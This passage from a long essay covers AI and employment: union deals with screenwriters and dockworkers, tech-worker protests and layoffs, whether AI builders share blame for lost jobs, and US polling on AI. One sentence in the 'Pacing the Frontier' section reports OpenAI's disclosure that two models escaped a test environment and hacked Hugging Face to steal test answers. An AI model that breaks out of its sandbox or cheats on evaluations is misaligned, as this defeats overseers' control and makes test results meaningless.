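Studies outside the United States have produced mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors, and a Danish study that found no discernible effect on overall employment. The Danish result carries some weight because the researchers could see which workplaces had adopted AI, whereas the ADP study identified only which occupations could use it. The Danish researchers' later work found no fall in early-career jobs that they could link to adoption, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same paper mentions evidence that firms using GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more junior software engineers.

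Goldman Sachs economists said in their 2027 outlook for the United States that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to arrive. According to Cameron, they expected another year of little hiring and few layoffs, followed by greater displacement. Their forecast is based on national data, which can look strong overall even when one age group is doing worse. They also warned that the full effect might appear only in a recession, since employment in routine jobs had dropped sharply in earlier recessions and had not recovered.

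People find it harder to assign blame for a lack of vacancies than for layoffs. A dismissed worker knows who made the decision, but a graduate with 150 unanswered applications cannot tell whether software took the jobs or whether the jobs ever existed. Executives' announcements about AI may be the clearest explanation available, whether or not they are true.

### What the screenwriters won

Unlike most employees, Hollywood's screenwriters had a say in whether their employers used AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, struck for 148 days from May to September 2023, at least as much over pay and the number of writers on each series as over AI.

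The contract said that AI could not be the author of a script, but it did not ban studios from using AI. Studios usually pay less for a rewrite than for a new script, so without this rule a studio could have generated a bad first draft with ChatGPT and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under the contract, an AI draft does not reduce the writer's fee or credit. A studio must also tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. It cannot require writers to use AI, but they may choose to if the studio agrees.

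The guild did not win a ban on training AI models with members' scripts, and only reserved the right to argue that the practice was unlawful. The AI terms also could not protect writers from other causes of job loss. The guild later counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one. That period included the strike, and studios were ordering fewer series.

### What the dockworkers won

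On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas in a dispute over pay and automation. They went back after three days, when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides did not settle the automation dispute until January. In December President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union, saying that the harm automation did to workers far outweighed the money it saved.

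The agreement, which the union and employers reached on 8 January 2025, bars fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce some semi-automated machinery, such as yard cranes that move containers under a person's supervision, but must provide union jobs to go with it. Almost 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030.

The dockworkers' and screenwriters' unions had unusual bargaining power. A closed port delays cargo that has few other routes, and the screenwriters' guild covers nearly everyone who writes for the big studios. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and a contractor translating lessons for Duolingo has no comparable power.

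Unlike the 1960 west coast agreement, this one may also help future dockworkers. The jobs that come with a crane go to whoever is working there when the crane arrives, including people the union has not yet admitted, but only until the contract expires.

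## Tech workers who build AI, object to it and lose jobs, 2017–2026

Dockworkers and screenwriters bargained with their employers over automation. Between 2017 and 2026, tech workers who build AI also protested against their employers, but seldom over the jobs their products might eliminate. After 2022 many of them lost their own jobs, and a few began to wonder whether they had helped eliminate other people's.

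### Protests over war, harassment and pay

The Tech Workers Coalition began in 2014 with meetings in members' apartments. Rachel Melendes, a cafeteria worker and labour organiser, and Matt Schaefer, an engineer, wanted programmers to see themselves as workers in the same industry as the people who served their lunch. Many more engineers joined after Donald Trump's election in 2016. In January 2017 the coalition led a protest of 70 people at Palantir, a data analysis company, against its surveillance work for the immigration authorities. The same year, members helped Facebook's cafeteria staff form a union, a rare case of engineers campaigning for lower-paid workers, though automation was not the issue.

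In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This was a partial victory for the employees, because Palantir reportedly took on some of the Maven work and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

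On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported that Google paid a departing executive $90 million even though the company had found a complaint against him credible. After the walkout, Google stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Two organisers left in 2019 and said managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied.

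*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' campaigns at Columbia University, sees a change around 2019. Until then tech workers had mostly protested about outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. Employers ignored or punished them, and many workers concluded that their interests differed from their bosses' and turned to their own pay and conditions. In 2019 engineers at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh formed the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States.

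The Alphabet Workers Union, for people who work for Google's parent company, followed in 2021. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, one of the union's leaders listed the issues on which it wanted to change the company. They were the contracts Google accepts, how it classifies workers, pay, sexism and racism, and did not include lost jobs.

### Protests since the layoffs

Lost jobs became a common complaint once technology companies began large layoffs in late 2022. Google dismissed 12,000 people in January 2023, and the Alphabet Workers Union started a campaign for job security that month. In July 2026 the union delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Google's headquarters, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). The signatories wanted guaranteed severance and a chance to leave voluntarily before anyone was laid off.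 They also wanted the option to take severance as paid leave, because employees on leave keep their health insurance and, if they are foreign, their visas.

Oracle's former employees had less success. In April 2026, more than 600 of them signed a letter asking for better severance and longer health cover. They claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, and Bansal reports that nothing happened.

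Meta employees objected when the company started recording their mouse movements and keystrokes to train its AI models, and more than 1,600 people signed a petition against the practice. In June Meta agreed to let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

Other protests in 2026 were about war and surveillance. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) is a similar statement by several worker groups. In May, Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise, hoping to stop the company from supplying AI to armed forces.

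By 2026 tech workers were protesting against displacement, but mainly to protect their own jobs. None of these campaigns asked an employer to stop selling software that replaces other companies' staff. This is understandable, since unions exist to protect their members, but it leaves few people inside the companies to speak for workers elsewhere, such as call-centre agents. Just under 6% of the industry's private-sector workers belong to a union. About 2,100 tech workers recently joined one at the University of California, where Belasco, one of the organisers, promised that "Zuckerberg-style mass firings" would not happen.

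### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that evening and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

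The signatories feared that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) connects the letter with the alarm this caused.

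The letter does not mention jobs, and its signatories hardly did either. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of names with the 70 comments people added. Nearly all the comments are about losing control of AI, cyberattacks or the race between companies. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic named labour markets as one of several things at risk, and a few others mentioned economic effects in general terms. Swante Scholz of Google was worried about complicity, though not in job losses. Scholz wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and said this made catastrophe more likely.

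The protest was unusual because company leaders joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Most staff did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi in support of the letter, quotes a count that puts the share who signed at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the count dates from the first evening and relies on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce.

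Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on although all would be better off if everyone stopped. The replaceability argument has the same structure. The signatories accepted that acting alone would change little, but they did not treat this as an excuse and asked the government to make joint action possible.

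They could have reasoned the same way about jobs. If only one company adopted Amodei's levy on AI revenue, it would lose customers to competitors, so the levy would also need a government to apply it to everyone, but the letter did not include a request for one.

### The industry's own layoffs

American technology companies laid off more than 500,000 people between 2022 and 2024, according to the University of Washington's UW News. Bansal counts nearly 400,000 more from the start of 2025 to June 2026. In November 2026, the technologist and writer Anil Dash put the total at "closer to a million" in his essay *The new robber barons aren’t ready for the fight*. These are counts of layoffs, and many of those laid off have since found other work.

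Companies mostly blamed the layoffs on high interest rates, falling revenue and overhiring during the pandemic. Dash argued in an earlier essay, *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (2026), that executives had long wanted cheaper and more obedient staff, and that AI gave them an excuse. Dash dismissed overhiring, which is hard to accept for a company like Block, whose staff had more than tripled in three years.

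The industry's engineers hand much of their work to AI. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. But writing code is only part of an engineer's job. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is enough evidence to reject the idea that sufficiently capable AI will cause mass layoffs, even among software engineers. The payroll data on young workers, however, suggest that AI may do more damage by reducing hiring than by causing layoffs.

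Young people may already be responding. Enrolment in American computer science programmes has fallen after a long rise, according to figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges. The figures don't show why fewer students are enrolling.

To study the effects of the early layoffs, University of Washington researchers recruited 29 laid-off American tech workers in 2023. The workers spent five weeks answering questions and replying to one another in a private Slack group. Many had found their work unfulfilling. Some had joined the industry to change the world and ended up "just moving pixels around", according to the lead author, Samuel So. Most still planned to stay in the industry. The researchers call this "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that harms the person who wants it.

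The participants were interested in organising but felt powerless. Twenty-nine volunteers cannot represent half a million people, and they lost their jobs before most companies were citing AI as a reason for layoffs. Later data suggest that the feeling spread. Confidence among tech workers fell by more than seven percentage points in a year, the largest drop in any industry tracked by the employer-review site Glassdoor, according to CIO Dive (2026). Glassdoor's chief economist, Daniel Zhao, attributed the drop to a weak job market, where tech workers "know they have less leverage".

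### Accounts of guilt and of being replaced

Shawn K, a software engineer with two decades of experience, lost a job paying $150,000 a year in April 2024. After losing jobs in 2008 and during the pandemic, he had found new ones within months. This time, he told Fortune (2025), he ended up living in a trailer, delivering food for DoorDash and selling his belongings on eBay. He blames AI and may be right, but technology companies were also laying off thousands of other engineers while he was looking for work.

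The journalist Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, began collecting accounts like this in 2025 for a series called *AI Killed My Job*. In the first instalment, workers at TikTok, Google and other technology companies described how AI was changing, worsening or replacing their work. Merchant had asked readers for the stories, so they do not show how common these experiences are.

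Few of these accounts express guilt. One that comes close is Signals in the Noise's *We Built the Machine That's Replacing Us*, by a former Cisco employee who had worked on the company's public messaging. The writer had told people for years that job losses were "a modest price" for what technology would bring, and had believed it. Then Cisco laid off the writer and 5,600 others and told the remaining staff to fill the gaps with AI tools. The writer admits assuming that people who worked with words and ideas were safe.

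Donald King joined the consulting firm PwC in 2021 and later talked his way into the team that built AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) for large corporate clients. He worked 60 to 80 hours a week and called it his dream job. He began to have doubts when his group made an agent that imitated a real person, according to *This 26-year-old was laid off from his ‘dream job’ at PwC* (Burleigh, 2025). He and his colleagues asked each other on a late-night call what they were building.

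In October 2024 King presented a set of AI agents that had won a company-wide competition. Two hours later PwC told him he was losing his job. He thinks the firm had hired too many people and does not believe that AI replaced him. Over the next year he noticed that some of his former clients were cutting staff, which he said was "100% connected" to the agents.

He may be right about the link, but he inferred it from the timing and no longer had inside knowledge of the clients. They could have been cutting staff for the same reasons he thinks PwC did. Engineers who feel guilty can be mistaken about the harm, as can executives who boast about AI.

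### What the builders think

The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 technology founders and chief executives for the best-known study of the industry's politics, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). They found them liberal on redistribution, social issues and trade but conservative on regulation, including the regulation of employment, a combination of views that other wealthy Americans rarely hold.

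A founder who thinks this way might let companies automate freely and use taxes to help the people who lose out, as Amodei proposes. The survey is from 2017, and some prominent founders have moved to the right since. Founders' views are also a poor guide to engineers' views, because engineers cannot set a company's policy and may need the employment rules that founders dislike.

In August 2026, Glassdoor published an analysis of what people write about AI in reviews of their employers. The share of positive comments fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. The number of comments rose by 240% in the year to May 2026, so the recent ones probably come from a much broader group of workers.

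*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports that software engineers were still more positive than negative about AI. Directors and more senior managers were the most enthusiastic. Customer service workers and accountants were among the most hostile, and 98% of comments by insurance claims adjusters were negative. Across all occupations, the most common complaint was about AI replacing people, but it made up only 20% of complaints. Another 14% came from workers who resented having to use AI tools, and 10% concerned surveillance or the use of AI to communicate with staff.

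Merchant thinks people like AI at work when they can decide how to use it and feel safe from it. A director can let AI write a memo and face no consequences if it contains a mistake, whereas an accountant has to answer for the error. This explanation fits the data, but AI may also be better at writing code than at settling insurance claims. Either way, an engineer who builds call-handling software may enjoy working with AI and underestimate how much call-center agents dislike it.

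Workers can like AI tools and still distrust their company's leaders. Glassdoor (2026) also found that technology was one of the industries where ratings of senior leaders had dropped sharply, after repeated layoffs and heavy spending on AI.

### Three workers and the tests of complicity

The protesters who went to Anthony Levandowski's house in 2014 held every Google employee responsible for everything Google did. The three tests of complicity (contribution, knowledge and choice) give different results for different tech workers. Workers can also be complicit in layoffs only if the layoffs were wrong, so the cases below assume that the employer gave little notice and no severance.

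A researcher at an AI company improves a general model that thousands of employers use for thousands of purposes, so she is far from any particular layoff. But Lepora and Goodin also consider how often a contribution leads to harm, and hers may contribute to many layoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her company's models lead employers to cut 200,000 jobs, and that her resignation would delay this by one day. Together, the workers would keep about 550 years of paid work, worth roughly $22 million at the call-centre agents' salary of $40,000, though each would gain only one day. Her resignation would not delay the cuts if employers could buy an equally good model from a competitor.

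An AI worker's knowledge of the risk to jobs counts against her. If she works at Anthropic, her chief executive has publicly forecast heavy job losses. The company's head of economics has given her some reason to doubt the forecast, but she cannot say the possibility never occurred to her. Her skills are scarce, so she could also leave for other well-paid work. Speaking out may be harder than leaving. Of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", 267 did so anonymously. Her best defence is that she is far removed from the harm.

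An engineer automating a client's call centre is much closer to the harm. He can see how many agents answer the calls, and the client may have told him how many it wants to cut. King was in a similar position. He knew that consultants were sometimes "hatchet men", but he did not expect what followed. That might excuse him if blame requires full awareness, but not if it requires only that he could have foreseen the result. The harm is partly reversible, because a client can start hiring again, as Klarna did, but by then the agents may have moved away or taken worse jobs.

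This engineer also has choices that the researcher lacks. He can ask what will happen to the agents before he starts, and he can propose software that drafts answers for them to give. If the client refuses, he must decide whether to stay on the project. If his visa depends on his job, he cannot safely leave. An engineer who has savings and other offers, knows the client's target and says nothing is the most clearly complicit of the three workers.

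Data labellers mark up examples or rate a model's answers so the model can learn from them. In 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. AI companies need this work, but each labeller adds very little to the model and is easy to replace. Labellers often do not know which product they are helping to build, and many have no better job to go to. On these facts, a labeller is not to blame for the lost jobs, even if her work helps train software that replaces call centre workers.

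The labeller in Nairobi is excused by her position, not by the task. In 2026 Meta moved some of its employees to a team where, they said, they labelled data for its AI model. They earned far more than contractors and knew what the model was for. They disliked the work so much that one asked in an internal chat, "can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?" They could only accept the move or leave, but leaving would have hurt them much less than it would hurt a labeller in Nairobi.

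Workers who label data for an AI system can also lose their jobs to it. A call centre that asks its agents to correct the software's draft answers is collecting the data it needs to manage without them. Former Oracle employees claimed that something similar happened to them. If so, they helped to displace themselves, though few people would call them complicit.

### The case against tech workers

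One of the forty dismissed agents in the call-centre example could make a strong case against tech workers. They earn several times what she did, and many own shares that gain value when customers buy software to cut staff. Their chief executives have said publicly that AI will take jobs. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees helped end a military contract, so tech workers can stop a project when they care enough. Since then they have organised over harassment, war, keystroke recording and their own severance. In 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a letter asking for a way to slow AI down, but did not mention jobs like hers in it.

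The replaceability argument, that a colleague would have taken the engineer's place, does not answer the agent's complaint that tech workers failed to act together. But it is hard to say how much of that failure each worker is responsible for. Most tech workers have no union through which to make joint decisions, and an engineer who would have joined a campaign for call-centre agents is not to blame for the fact that nobody started one.

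Many tech workers would reply that they have little power over how customers use their products. If true, this answers the test of choice and makes their contribution smaller, since the customer makes the final decision, but it doesn't change what they knew. The reply is more convincing now than it was in 2018, when companies were competing for engineers and were reluctant to lose them. The laid-off workers in the University of Washington study had good reason to feel powerless, but an AI researcher whom several companies want to hire has less excuse.

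A second reply is that AI benefits other people. This matters to whether the layoffs were wrong, but not to any of the three tests, because a person can contribute knowingly and freely to something good. Large price cuts made automation seem much fairer to the people Magistro and colleagues surveyed, so the reply can be persuasive where customers gain a lot. The call centre's customers, however, would save only $2 a year. Even large benefits to customers do not excuse an employer that gives its agents no notice or severance when its savings could pay for both.

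The last reply is that tech workers are losing their jobs too. Dash complains that most outsiders do not distinguish a technology company's staff from its owners, even though tech workers are "in the same boat" as everyone else. In November Dash warned that decent people in the industry would be lumped in with its tycoons unless they pushed for change. This reply answers the charge that all tech workers profit from automation well. It also suggests that they lack power, since a company that can dismiss an engineer two hours after a prize-winning presentation is unlikely to let him decide how clients use his software.

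But losing a job later does not change what someone did earlier. King built his agents before PwC dismissed him, and the former Cisco employee called job losses a small downside while other people were losing their jobs. Their later choices are easier to judge because they now know more. King turned down offers from large technology companies and started a marketing agency that builds AI agents for clients. He says he is being cautious about the consequences.

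## What the public thinks of AI and its makers, 2023–2026

Some tech workers have begun to ask how much they are to blame for lost jobs, but pollsters have not asked the public that question. Since 2023 they have asked about AI, the companies that make it and a few famous executives, and most Americans have answered unfavourably.

### Confidence in the companies

Gallup found that the share of people with high confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in June 2026. In the year to June 2026, the share with very little or no confidence rose from 32% to 41%, and Gallup recorded no similar rise for any other institution in the poll. A nine-point rise is too big to be chance in polls of about 1,000 people. The share with high confidence fell by only four points that year, so many of the newly distrustful probably used to have "some" confidence.

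Americans have little confidence in most institutions. Gallup's average confidence rating for 14 of them, including Congress and the churches, was 27%, one point above the record low.

Americans also doubt AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults that February, about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Opinions vary by company, though. Anthropic came 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in a May 2026 ranking by Axios (2026) and the pollster Harris.

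### Concern about AI

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
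| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Only 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, half the share in 2021. Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the months after ChatGPT's release. Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

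In other polls, opinion of AI improved after 2023 and then worsened again. In the survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, when 3,270 adults took part. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults that March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier.

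Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew found that 71% expect this over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's poll, the figure rose from 56% to 70% in under a year. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of workers were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

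About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. Most don't want AI to go away, but 64% said in an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### The young turn against it

Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV, an education investor. Over the previous year, the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, thinks the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers.

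The Bentley survey shows the same change in views of employers. Among people aged 18 to 29, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by 13 points, to 75%. Results for one age group in a single survey can change by chance, but Pew found the same shift with different respondents and questions.

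### Executives, and the engineers nobody asks about

The progressive polling project Navigator Research, in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), and the polling firm Verasight both asked about named executives in 2026. The figures are the percentages of respondents who viewed each executive favourably, viewed them unfavourably, or did not know them.

| Executive | Verasight, April | Navigator Research, October |
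|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 34 / 47 / 2 | 36 / 56 / – |
| Mark Zuckerberg | – | 27 / 53 / – |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 18 / 28 / 31 | 13 / 22 / 65 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 12 / 13 / 50 | 6 / 12 / 83 |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 18 / 12 / 45 | – |

Musk and Zuckerberg are famous and unpopular, but the people who run the leading AI companies are mostly unknown, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). Altman was much better known in Verasight's poll than in Navigator's, perhaps because Verasight listed each executive's company beside the name. Huang was the only executive in either poll whom more people liked than disliked, according to Verasight.

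These figures cast doubt on some stronger results. Common Dreams (2026), a left-wing news site, reports a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of people aged 18 to 34 did not trust a list of technology chief executives, including Amodei and Altman, to act responsibly. Many of them had probably never heard of Amodei and may have been giving their opinion of AI bosses in general.

None of these polls includes a question about engineers. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, newsletter writer Alberto's compilation of polls up to May 2026, has a section headed "Americans don't like the people building AI", but every poll in it is about chief executives or their influence on politics. Questions about AI companies don't measure opinion of engineers either, since a respondent who distrusts OpenAI may be thinking of its owners or its chatbot. No poll seems to show whether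 the public blames tech workers for lost jobs, and it would be a mistake to infer that it does from Zuckerberg's unpopularity.

### Who should pay? The Blue Rose poll

A few pollsters have asked who should pay for displacement. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, polled 6,594 Americans through online panels and asked them to choose between two priorities for the government. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give companies incentives to innovate and keep America ahead, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports that 58% preferred helping workers and 20% preferred the incentives, while the rest were unsure. Trump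 voters also preferred helping workers, by 50% to 24%.

In another question, 55% agreed that tech companies' earnings from AI should be limited and that the companies should be "held financially responsible" for the American jobs AI destroys, while 24% chose the alternative, that companies should profit as much as the free market allows. When Blue Rose asked how to pay for a programme to protect workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million.

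*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually defends the industry, calls the poll a Democratic messaging document. It mainly objects that the questions force a false choice between workers and companies, when higher productivity can raise living standards for everybody. The objection is sound, because a person who wanted to help displaced workers without capping anyone's profits had no answer to choose. The statement about financial responsibility also combines two claims, so nobody can tell how many of the 55% wanted companies to pay and how many just disliked unlimited profits.

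ITIF's other charges are weaker. It says Blue Rose primed people with talk of a "rigged" economy, but the question about a rigged system comes from a separate survey three months earlier. It also accuses the firm of hiding an even split, with 44% optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, but Blue Rose printed that result and wrote in the heading above it that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF is right that the firm was testing messages. One sample advertisement claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which no mainstream forecast supports, and the final chart shows how much different videos raised support for Democrats. The firm's purpose probably influenced its choice of questions, but that does not make the answers false.

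People seem to want workers helped even without Blue Rose's wording. In an Ipsos poll that month, almost 75% of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent AI job losses, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. That is more than chose Blue Rose's option, perhaps because the Ipsos question named no cost. In Ladreit's 2022 survey, 84% thought firms should help workers they lay off, whatever the cause. No neutral question similarly backs up the 55% support for making *tech companies* pay. Blue Rose's wording also shifts the cost away from the employer who dismissed the workers. In the call-centre example, the software's vendor would pay, though the call centre's owner chose to cut forty jobs.

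### How much the wording matters

Blue Rose's results give reason for caution about any poll on AI and jobs, because mentioning AI seems to add to people's alarm. When Blue Rose asked people whether they were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year, 52% were. When it asked about losing a job in the next year *because of AI*, 56% were. The second figure should be smaller, since job losses caused by AI are only some of all job losses.

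Naming AI also changes what people say about companies. In early 2026, 47% of Americans trusted technology companies at least somewhat to "use technology responsibly", according to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). In Gallup's survey of a randomly recruited panel, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The Democratic firm Blue Rose also got 27% when it asked an online panel about tech companies developing AI, in a poll reported by the campaign group Climate Power (2026).

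General ratings of AI vary even more. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters at the start of March 2026 found that 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively (Fortune, 2026). About a week later, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether "artificial intelligence programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and they split evenly, 39% to 39%. People may view a program they use more favourably than AI in general. In the same series the previous July, "good" had led by 20 points, so opinion has declined under the milder wording too.

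Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, which excluded "opt-in" panels that anybody can join. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample.

All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, though the margins differ greatly. Pew and Gallup, which offer a middle answer, found only 9% positive. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October Ipsos poll without a middle answer, in which 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad. The 9% and 42% figures can therefore both be accurate. Strong views were mostly negative, with 17% in the Ipsos poll calling AI extremely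 bad for society and 2% extremely good. Yet people were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public. In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Most of the experts had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. According to Alberto's compilation, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

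The gap on work was wider still. According to The Decoder's summary of the *AI Index*, a yearly report from Stanford University, 73% of experts and 23% of the public had a positive view. But Pew had asked about AI's effect on *how people do their jobs*, so an expert could think that AI will make work more pleasant and still expect there to be less of it.

The experts may know more about what the systems can do, but they are also paid to build or study them, and in 2024 they had unusually good job prospects. Knowing about language models gives them no special insight into whether a call centre will dismiss its staff, which depends on employers and demand. The survey predates most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on AI, and the experts may be gloomier now.

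### The United States and other countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. South-East Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI, and North Americans and Europeans the most sceptical. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average is 54%, and the share reaches 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore.

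Some of the difference comes from the samples. Ipsos, one of the index's main sources, polls online, and in countries such as Indonesia its respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the population. This isn't a problem in Singapore, where nearly everyone is online. Trust in American regulation of AI is also low abroad. In 25 countries that Pew polled in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union, according to AI News.

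Indonesians and Singaporeans can read the same forecasts from the same chief executives. If those forecasts alone turned people against AI, opinion should have soured there too.

### Did executives talk the public into it?

Several people in the industry attribute the backlash to messaging about AI. Huang complained in January 2026 that the backlash had been "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers", according to Futurism. Alberto, a critic of the companies, also considers their messaging the main cause. He argues that the companies warned that AI would take people's jobs while selling the products that would do it. But he concedes that the polls show only correlations, and that nobody knows which opinion led to which.

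The dates give this explanation mixed support. Pew's big jump in concern came by 2023, well before Amodei's unemployment forecast of May 2025. By then AI leaders had issued a different warning, when Amodei and Altman both signed a May 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction. The rise in Quinnipiac's job figure fits better, because it came between April 2025 and March 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, Amazon and Block all predicted that AI would eliminate jobs. But layoffs and weak hiring occurred in the same months, so the dates cannot separate the effect of the executives' predictions from that of the job market.

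Several AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, and their warnings filled the news. One Anthropic employee's warning about human extinction drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios. Yet in early October Navigator Research found that 46% of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 45% an unfavourable one, compared with 42% and 51% in September. These polls are weak evidence of how the warnings affected opinion, because the September poll may already have reflected the public's reaction. Donald Trump had also met AI executives at the White House between the two polls, and opinion recovered most among Republicans and older men.

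Experiments are better evidence. When Baobao Zhang and Anil Menon showed people forecasts that powerful AI would arrive sooner, anxiety about jobs rose only slightly. Reassurance would probably not work either, since 67% of respondents in another Blue Rose survey distrusted leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

### Decades of broken trust

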